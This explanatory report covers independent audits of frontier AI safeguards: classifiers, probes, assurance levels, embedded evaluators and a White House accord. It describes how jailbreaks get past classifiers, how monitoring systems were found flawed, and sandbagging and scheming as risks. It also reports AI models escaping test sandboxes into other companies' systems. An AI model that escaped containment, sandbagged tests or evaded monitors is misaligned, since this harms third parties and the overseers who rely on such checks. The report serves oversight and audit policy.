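# Independent audits of frontier AI models' source code and misuse safeguards

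## What an AI service consists of and what an audit of it means

In an independent audit of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that built it check the company's claims about the model's safety and security. They use non-public material, such as internal test results, training records and the programs that run the service. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, and the companies say they have measures to stop customers from misusing them, such as to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Outsiders can test little of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that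 AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or the food supply.

A chatbot is a service with many parts, not a single model that an inspector could take apart. Several of the parts that matter most for misuse are outside the model.

### One request, from login to account ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with computer security work. The company's servers first check whether the user has logged in, whether they have exceeded their usage limit, and whether the company has granted them any special permissions. The software then combines the question with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat site, claude.ai, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful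 requests.

The request also passes through a classifier, a separate model that screens text for forbidden content. In an older design, one classifier reads the request and another reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by the Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Running a large classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so one that needs less compute screens everything first and passes on only what seems suspicious, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to the slower and more accurate one. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it composes an answer. On live traffic, this system flagged 0.05%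 of exchanges.

Fable 5.1 has a screen of this type for cybersecurity. A probe checks all traffic, a second model examines whatever the probe escalates, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the exchange. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable.

If the classifiers flag nothing, the main model either answers or refuses, because it has also been trained to refuse some requests itself. The service logs these exchanges, and automated monitors search the logs for patterns that no single exchange would show. Staff review the worst cases, and the company can then warn a user or restrict or close the account. The company can also use the logs to tune its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sampled conversations about finding software flaws from its monitoring probes and had a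 language model grade them, using a method meant to preserve users' privacy.

Source code consists of the human-written programs that train, serve and monitor a model. Weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. The rest of the service consists of settings, which an employee may be able to change in a minute, and procedures, which staff may not always follow.

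| Part of the service | What it mostly consists of |
|---|---|
| Account checks and usage limits | Source code and settings; staff procedures where the company vets customers |
| System prompt | A setting, in plain text |
| Classifiers and probes | Weights of their own, the code that runs them, and a threshold, which is a setting |
| Main model, including its trained refusals | Weights |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Source code and routing settings |
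| Logging and automated monitoring | Source code, often with further classifiers, and settings for what to keep |
| Human review and account bans | Staff procedures |

The code that compares a classifier's score with a threshold does not show which requests score highly, because that depends on the classifier's weights. It may not show the current threshold either. Brundage and colleagues warn that small changes, such as relaxing a filter or altering the routing for some users at certain times of day, can materially change how easily people can misuse a system.

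### What training leaves behind

Training starts with the choice of data. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic used public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the collection with classifiers. Leaving dangerous material out of the data is one possible safeguard. In pre-training, the long and expensive stage, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but behaves erratically. Fine-tuning, or post-training, adjusts the weights again to produce an assistant that follows some instructions and refuses others. For this stage, Anthropic uses crowd workers to choose between candidate answers and to try to provoke bad ones.

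All this produces records, if the company keeps them: lists of datasets and filters, the training code, logs of each run, accounts of how much computing power each task used, and snapshots of the weights taken during training. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

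The public sees very little of the trail. Anthropic describes the data and process behind the 5.1 models in less than a page of a document of more than 200 pages. The next such document appeared in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents as they come out, found no meaningful change in that part from earlier editions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### One model, two products

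Two Anthropic products show that safeguards lie partly outside the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The two products share everything in the weights, including trained refusals, but differ in what surrounds the weights and in who can get access.

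The previous pair gives some idea of how much difference that can make. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a complete working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built around the Firefox browser (with some of the browser's usual defences removed). Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1, which has identical weights. Fable's classifiers fired so consistently on the tests that it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8, the fallback model. So the underlying model is very good at writing exploits, but the public product offers no advantage in this area over an older model. That remains true of the product only as long as the classifiers work, and nobody could check it by studying the main model's weights.

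*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, grades outsiders' access to a model using terms that recur throughout the debate. With black-box access, testers send in questions and see only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next fragment of text. White-box access means access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The boundaries between these terms vary, and Brundage and colleagues list logits alongside black-box access in the most basic audit they propose.

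The grades describe access to a model, though, and Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model from the system that a company builds around it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, so an examiner could not learn from the weights alone what separates the two products.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Brundage and colleagues define "audit" more narrowly than common usage, which applies the word to almost any outside test. In their terms, an evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. A frontier AI audit does both, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information, and covers the company's practices as well as its products. Red-teaming, in which skilled testers try to defeat a safeguard to measure its strength, is a kind of evaluation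 and may provide evidence for an audit.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard, so it requires a standard to exist first. Hurel and colleagues distinguish third-party evaluation of a model from "conformity assessment", which checks a deployed system against the requirements of a particular sector.

By these definitions, much of the outside work that companies now cite is evaluation. Anthropic ran most of the tests on the 5.1 models itself and brought in external evaluators for some. One group looked at how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It mentioned Anthropic's earlier estimates of how much its models speed up its own staff, but said that checking the method behind those estimates was outside the scope of its work. That is a proper limit for an evaluator to set, but it leaves the company's estimates unaudited.

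Auditors distinguish between a claim, the criterion for judging it, the evidence, and the scope. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in response to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that had prompted US export controls. The claim, reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), is that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". The criterion sets out what counts as a block, which cases to include, and what rate is good enough. Without an agreed criterion, an auditor can confirm little beyond the arithmetic. The evidence would be test transcripts, production logs and the classifier itself. The scope is one technique, on one product, at one date, so the 99% rate can't be applied to future attacks.

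The claim itself may need clarifying before anyone can test it. In one passage of its 5.1 document, Anthropic says that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, and in another that it has none. An auditor would have to ask Anthropic which it means, and for which customers, and would probably get a sensible answer, but a reader of the public document has no way to ask.

The last term is assurance, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Auditors in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor typically reports that some checks found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers more evidence and states that the claim is right in all important respects, though this is still not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels, and they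 caution that audits at the lower levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

### How far the comparison with accounting goes

Financial auditing is the obvious precedent. An outside firm reads a company's confidential books and publishes a short opinion, which investors rely on without seeing the books themselves. Commercial secrecy, at least, does not rule out auditing, since companies already show sensitive material to accountants, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire.

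AI audits differ from financial audits first in their criteria. Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, described its members' current practices and noted that prescribed standards for outside assessment did not exist. Five months later, Brundage and colleagues still called such standards nascent. An auditor who finds that a company does what it promised has no settled standard for judging whether the promise was adequate.

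Timing is the other difficulty. Accounts cover a finished year, whose sales can no longer change, but an AI service keeps changing under the same name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. One safeguard, aimed at people using Fable to develop rival frontier models, at first altered their requests without notifying them during use, though Anthropic had disclosed this in its documentation. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that after an angry reaction, the company dropped the covert version within 48 hours. Anthropic amended its documentation to describe an open fallback to an Opus model instead. It added the new jailbreak classifier by 1 July. A revision on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to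 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 was out by 1 September.

An audit of the safeguards completed in the launch week would have been out of date within days and badly out of date by August, even if the auditor had made no mistakes. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They propose that every finding list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. They also worry about audits that cover the wrong thing. A company runs many models and variants, some only for its own staff, and an accurate, clean report on the best-known product may still mislead readers about the company.

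Hardly anyone in this debate opposes outside checking in principle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to the whole company; the Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessments where they are useful, to complement but never replace the developer's own work; others want governments to require the audits or carry them out. Behind these positions are factual disagreements about how much an expert can learn from code and weights that well-designed outside tests would miss, how to measure a safeguard's strength, and whether a safeguard that does well in testing will also hold up across hundreds of millions of users, a few of whom are determined to get around it. There are also questions about power, such as whether an auditor can publish an unwelcome finding when the company pays it and gives it access, how much shareholders can make a company disclose, and whether the company's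 directors would understand an audit report well enough to act on it.

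## The case for a full audit with inside access

Safety claims about an AI service mostly concern things the public cannot see, and Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. A company may keep its most dangerous systems for its own staff, or give selected customers versions with fewer restrictions, and nobody could discover either by testing the public chatbot. Companies also withhold details that would help attackers, such as their analysis of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. A future model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which testers call sandbagging.

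On this view, publishing more would help only up to a point, because some of the information should stay secret and only specialists can understand much of the rest. The company's safety staff have the information and the expertise, but their employer also wants to launch on time, and their managers can press them to narrow a test or approve a release early. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside specialists to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can use.

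Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and several of his co-authors come from organisations that already test models for AI companies. They have a stake in the proposal, but they also have some of the limited practical experience in the field.

### Why the whole company

Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. This can happen when an auditor examines only the best-known product or relies on a finding after the settings have changed. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but still do harm inside a larger program that gives it tools and lets it work for hours.

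An auditor can also misjudge a company's security, because the company may guard its public service well but its stored weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers, usage limits or account checks, so an auditor who examined only those safeguards would miss the main risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

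They therefore want the lead auditor to study the company's computing hardware and decision-making along with its models and software. Training a large model takes a lot of hardware, so if the company's records of its computing power are inconsistent, it may be running something it has not disclosed, or it may not know what its own staff are doing. Studying decision-making can show the auditor who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under, which helps the auditor judge how far to trust it.

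Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for auditing how developers use their models internally. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems through misconfigured test environments during cybersecurity tests. News reports described a similar case at Meta in August. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

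In these cases, though, models did damage during the companies' own tests, without any customer misusing them. The cases are good evidence that an audit should cover more than released products, but weaker evidence that outsiders cannot test the safeguards on those products.

### Four levels of assurance

Some conclusions don't justify the cost of deep access, so Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost and date estimates are from January 2026. The costs are very rough, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

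| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

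At level 1, an auditor studies one system. They query several versions of the model through an API, see its written-out reasoning and logits, and can switch the safety classifiers on and off. The company supplies an outline of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model, which the auditor largely takes at face value. The auditor has time to run private tests of dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming and compare the company's policies with its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss a capability that takes skill to draw out, or a system that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

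Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather first-hand. They get grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and reports of past incidents. They also read the unredacted safety cases, which are the company's structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They can remove every safeguard to see what each contributes, and they interview staff in several departments. They might then confirm that the company's capability tests give the results it reported, and that it followed its own release procedure. They could catch sloppy practice or selective reporting of favourable results. But they work from samples, and they assume that these are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

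Level 3 removes most of those assumptions. Several accredited auditors have white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision, and automated monitoring that runs for years. Someone other than the company pays them. They could report that they see every major training run and that the computing records rule out a hidden run above an agreed size. A reader who believed the company would take any opportunity to cheat still wouldn't rely on their report when the stakes were very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

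Level 4 is for that reader. Its methods resemble those of arms control, with tamper-evident logs, hardware that can prove what it ran, unannounced inspections, and separate audit teams with no shared dependencies. The conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits could, for example, check compliance with a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards.

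They propose level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best of existing practice. They consider a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, one of the first examples. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art. The newest systems are the least well understood, and an auditor's mistake about them could do the most harm. They do not ask for levels 3 and 4 yet because nobody can deliver them, and they warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

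People who distrust a company have the strongest reason to want an audit, but levels 1 and 2 both require some trust in the company. The case for level 2 is strongest if weak safeguards come more often from carelessness than from lying, which may well be true.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a company claims that a new classifier blocks a known jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. An auditor sets out to check this claim at level 2, using the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

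The auditor first has to set the criterion, including whether a partial answer counts as a block. The contract sets the scope, but the auditor chooses the measures and can widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measures and passing mark before seeing any results, as medical researchers do with trials, so that nobody can adjust the criteria afterwards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also starts from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify.

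Next the auditor obtains the classifier, its current threshold, the code that decides which requests it sees, and a sample of production logs. Training records would show whether the company tested the classifier on examples it had been trained on, which would inflate the 99%. The auditor must also confirm that customers get the same model and settings, for example by comparing a statistical signature of the audited model's answers with one from the public service. If the company refuses one of the auditor's requests without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields.

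The auditors then repeat a sample of the company's own tests. If the results match, the company probably reported those tests honestly, but it may have run others and left them out, so the auditors should ask for those too.

Repeating a test cannot show whether it was hard enough, so the auditor also designs new ones. Skilled red-teamers try hard to break the classifier, because a safeguard that holds against weak attacks may fail against strong ones. They also run the model with the classifier off to find out how much the trained refusals stop on their own. The company has to agree not to look at, keep or train on these private tests, because otherwise its next model could pass them without being any safer. Some testers plant marker text in their material so they can later detect whether a model has trained on it.

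An auditor can use interviews to learn what the files leave out, such as who can change the threshold, who approved the release, and what happens when an alert comes in at the weekend. People in different departments may remember the same decision differently. Release checklists and decision records show whether staff followed the written policy.

The company sees a draft of the report so that it can correct factual errors, and the auditor records any objections that remain. The report states what the auditor examined, what they left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning, and any fixes they recommend. The board and senior executives get the full version, and the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The company may also fix faults before publication, which is good for users, but readers could then see fewer faults than the auditor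 first found.

The audit's finding then has to be kept up to date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour for changes. For a product whose safeguards change as often as Fable 5's did, the automated checks would matter more than the scheduled reviews. However, there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

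### Keeping secrets safe

An auditor with this much access is also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, list seven ways outside access can go wrong, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work ends. They rate these risks for six types of access, ranging from asking a model questions to reaching its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The precautions follow ordinary security principles, such as giving each person only the access the task requires, and only for a limited time.

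In practice, this means the company grants access in stages. An auditor checking the 99% claim might start with documents and the programming interface, then get read-only access to the logs for two weeks, and examine the classifier's weights only on a company machine in a company office. Brundage and colleagues would let a company show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

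Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely. A remote evaluator needs login details that work over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might reach the weights. On site, the company can supply the computers, supervise the work and check what leaves the building. The European Central Bank already inspects banks this way, with inspectors who work in lockable rooms and can read the bank's systems but not change them. Patent litigation is an even closer precedent, because it involves reviewing source code. Under model rules from a federal court in California, the other side's reviewers read a company's code on that company's secured computers. They take no copies, and the company logs each inspection.

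A more technical option is the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that could let an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in live use.

These measures protect weights better than ideas, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but a useful training trick might fit in a sentence. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators in the office will overhear things outside their remit. They suggest seating evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They also point out that the companies' own engineers may be free to move directly to a rival, so a well-vetted evaluator could in some respects be the smaller risk.

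### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 the debate centred on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work in a company's offices with access similar to that of its staff. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. One was a flaw in how the system recognised traffic from those agents, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, though they could not query the model involved.

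In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a coalition of testing organisations that includes METR and AVERI. The letter's conditions apply to every frontier developer, though The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) presented it as a reply to the two companies' pledges.

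The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The developer must not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings. Evaluators should be able to go straight to the board and publish their findings after a limited period for redactions. They also need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings.

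Joe Bak-Coleman objected in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement. The letter also sets terms for access and independence, but no standard that a company would have to meet. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the related question of how to make sure the promised access produces useful results.

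OpenAI's first arrangements fell short of the letter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. The terms include access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as talks with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks from early December and can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much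 more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought OpenAI appeared to be walking back its pledge.

As a check on misuse safeguards, OpenAI's initial assessments are limited more by their subject matter than by the assessors' access. They focus on whether models behave as intended and on safeguards during training and internal use, rather than on the classifiers, account checks and bans meant to stop customers from misusing a released model. Apollo's four months would be long enough for a level 2 audit, but its team is studying one type of risk, and a level 2 auditor would look at the company's practices more broadly.

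### Cost, delay and too few auditors

The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of what this work costs. METR and Redwood had planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues estimate that the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit, but it covered only one incident, so their estimates may be too low for audits that involve searching large logs.

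Companies may also fear that audits will take up engineers' time and slow other work. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of the preparation is the same as for any new employee, and that standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the rest. Incidents also cause delays, and OpenAI reported that the one involving Hugging Face temporarily slowed its model development. Nobody can know whether an earlier audit would have prevented it, but evaluators who already had contracts, access and some knowledge of the systems could at least have started investigating sooner.

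Audits also carry a legal risk, because an auditor's written findings can end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a US judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. Agreements can require auditors to warn the developer of such demands and to seek confidential treatment, but Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk. They also concede that, while audits are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them bear this risk.

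The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. The same organisation, METR, did the March pilot, took part in the OpenAI investigation and is one of the four partners in the November programme. A full audit requires knowledge of AI, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations have all of this expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result, and that the field train academic researchers to take part in audits. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs under a lead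 auditor. Even so, Charnock and colleagues expect that testing organisations may have to take staff away from research and from testing models before release.

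## The case for company-run testing with confidential outside checks

Developers tend to favour having their own staff run most of the safety tests, while outsiders confirm particular results or supply skills the company lacks, under agreed terms and largely in confidence. The shortage of auditors would matter less under this arrangement because outsiders would have less to do.

One argument for company-run testing is that the company's testers know the system best. They know how their colleagues built the model, which safeguards have failed before and what changed last week, all of which an outsider would have to learn first. Even repeating one of the company's tests is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are,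 can also affect the result. Company staff can rerun their tests whenever something changes, which is an advantage with a product like Fable 5, whose safeguards changed several times in one summer.

Theft is another concern, because every extra tester with access is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. Weights and source code are trade secrets, and a company can't undo the theft of its weights. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they receive any.

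Another problem is that a full description of a safeguard would help people get past it. If Anthropic published its classifiers' thresholds and the kinds of harmful request they tend to miss, attackers would have much less work to do. The Forum raises this concern even about the documents that companies give to reviewers.

The arguments about secrecy are strong reasons to keep an auditor's evidence confidential, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a vetted auditor, who can work in the company's offices on its computers. The argument about knowledge depends on managers listening to their staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the report is right, people who knew the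 system well saw a problem coming, but their knowledge didn't change what the company did.

### What the Frontier Model Forum wants from outsiders

Developers' safety frameworks, their written policies for handling severe risks, typically have two stages. Staff first test whether a new model has reached a threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum describes three functions outsiders can serve at either stage: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

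Confirmation means checking the company's work. Outsiders may rerun some of the tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. They may also review the method, because a model that does well on questions about pathogens may only know a lot of microbiology, and one that does well in hacking exercises may be good at puzzles but not at attacking real networks. Or they may review the company's whole argument, from the test results to the decision to release. A common flaw in these arguments is treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

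Each kind of check misses something. Reviewing a test's method won't reveal mistakes made in running it, though rerunning the test might. Reviewing an argument means relying on documents, and the Forum acknowledges that these describe the safeguards as designed, which may differ from what is running.

For robustness, outsiders test the model using their own methods. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well a model can do AI research unaided, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. This outside testing also includes red-teaming. The Forum acknowledges that red-teamers find that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities within reach. It also accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

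Supplementation means that outsiders lend the company expertise or labor. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design a test that the company's own staff could not. This can greatly improve the company's testing, but the specialist isn't judging the company's claims, so the work isn't an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

The Forum suggests that some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. That would save scarce testers for the models that most need them. But the company's own tests usually determine how close a model is to a threshold, so if those tests underestimate how close it is, the company will also ask for too little outside checking.

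### Outside testing at OpenAI

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts, which roughly correspond to the Forum's robustness, confirmation and supplementation.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early version of a model. GPT-5's evaluations included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Cybersecurity and biology testers had versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which may reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that isn't visible in the answers alone. OpenAI also shared some of its own results with testers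 and kept none of their data where they needed this.

In a methodology review, outsiders assess OpenAI's experiments without repeating them. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do, its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skills for such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its results and methods with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is probably the best example in favour of the developers' view, because the outsiders improved an experiment they could not have run themselves.

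OpenAI asked specialists to probe helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with their own biology scenarios. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to success, which the specialists could only estimate because none of them was a beginner.

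Most of this work measures what a model can do. OpenAI runs separate red-teaming exercises to stress-test particular safeguards, so an outsider who helped with the capability tests may know little about how well the classifiers work.

OpenAI does not say how many days the independent evaluators had before each release. More recent periods range from six days for the Hugging Face investigation to four months for Apollo Research. Access has also deepened. In 2025, OpenAI by default gave testers models that were ready, or nearly ready, for the public, whereas access under its November 2026 programme can include source code and training data.

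OpenAI offers to pay its assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval for what they publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes replacing this approval with a limited period for redactions.

### The White House accord

The US government has endorsed a version of this approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk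 (xAI). In December the White House listed Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.

The text is two pages long and has its own title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Long quotations from it appear in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
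2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

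The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports that Trump also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, which is close to the developers' argument about knowledge.

The phrase "as intended" makes the company's own design the standard for the audit. If a company expects a classifier to stop six attacks in ten, and it does, the auditor could report that it is operating as intended without considering whether six is enough. An auditor could go further, but the commitment does not require it.

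The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
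| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force inside the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards have to exist. This could work well if the auditors spend January learning the systems. But if a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be judging its own work.

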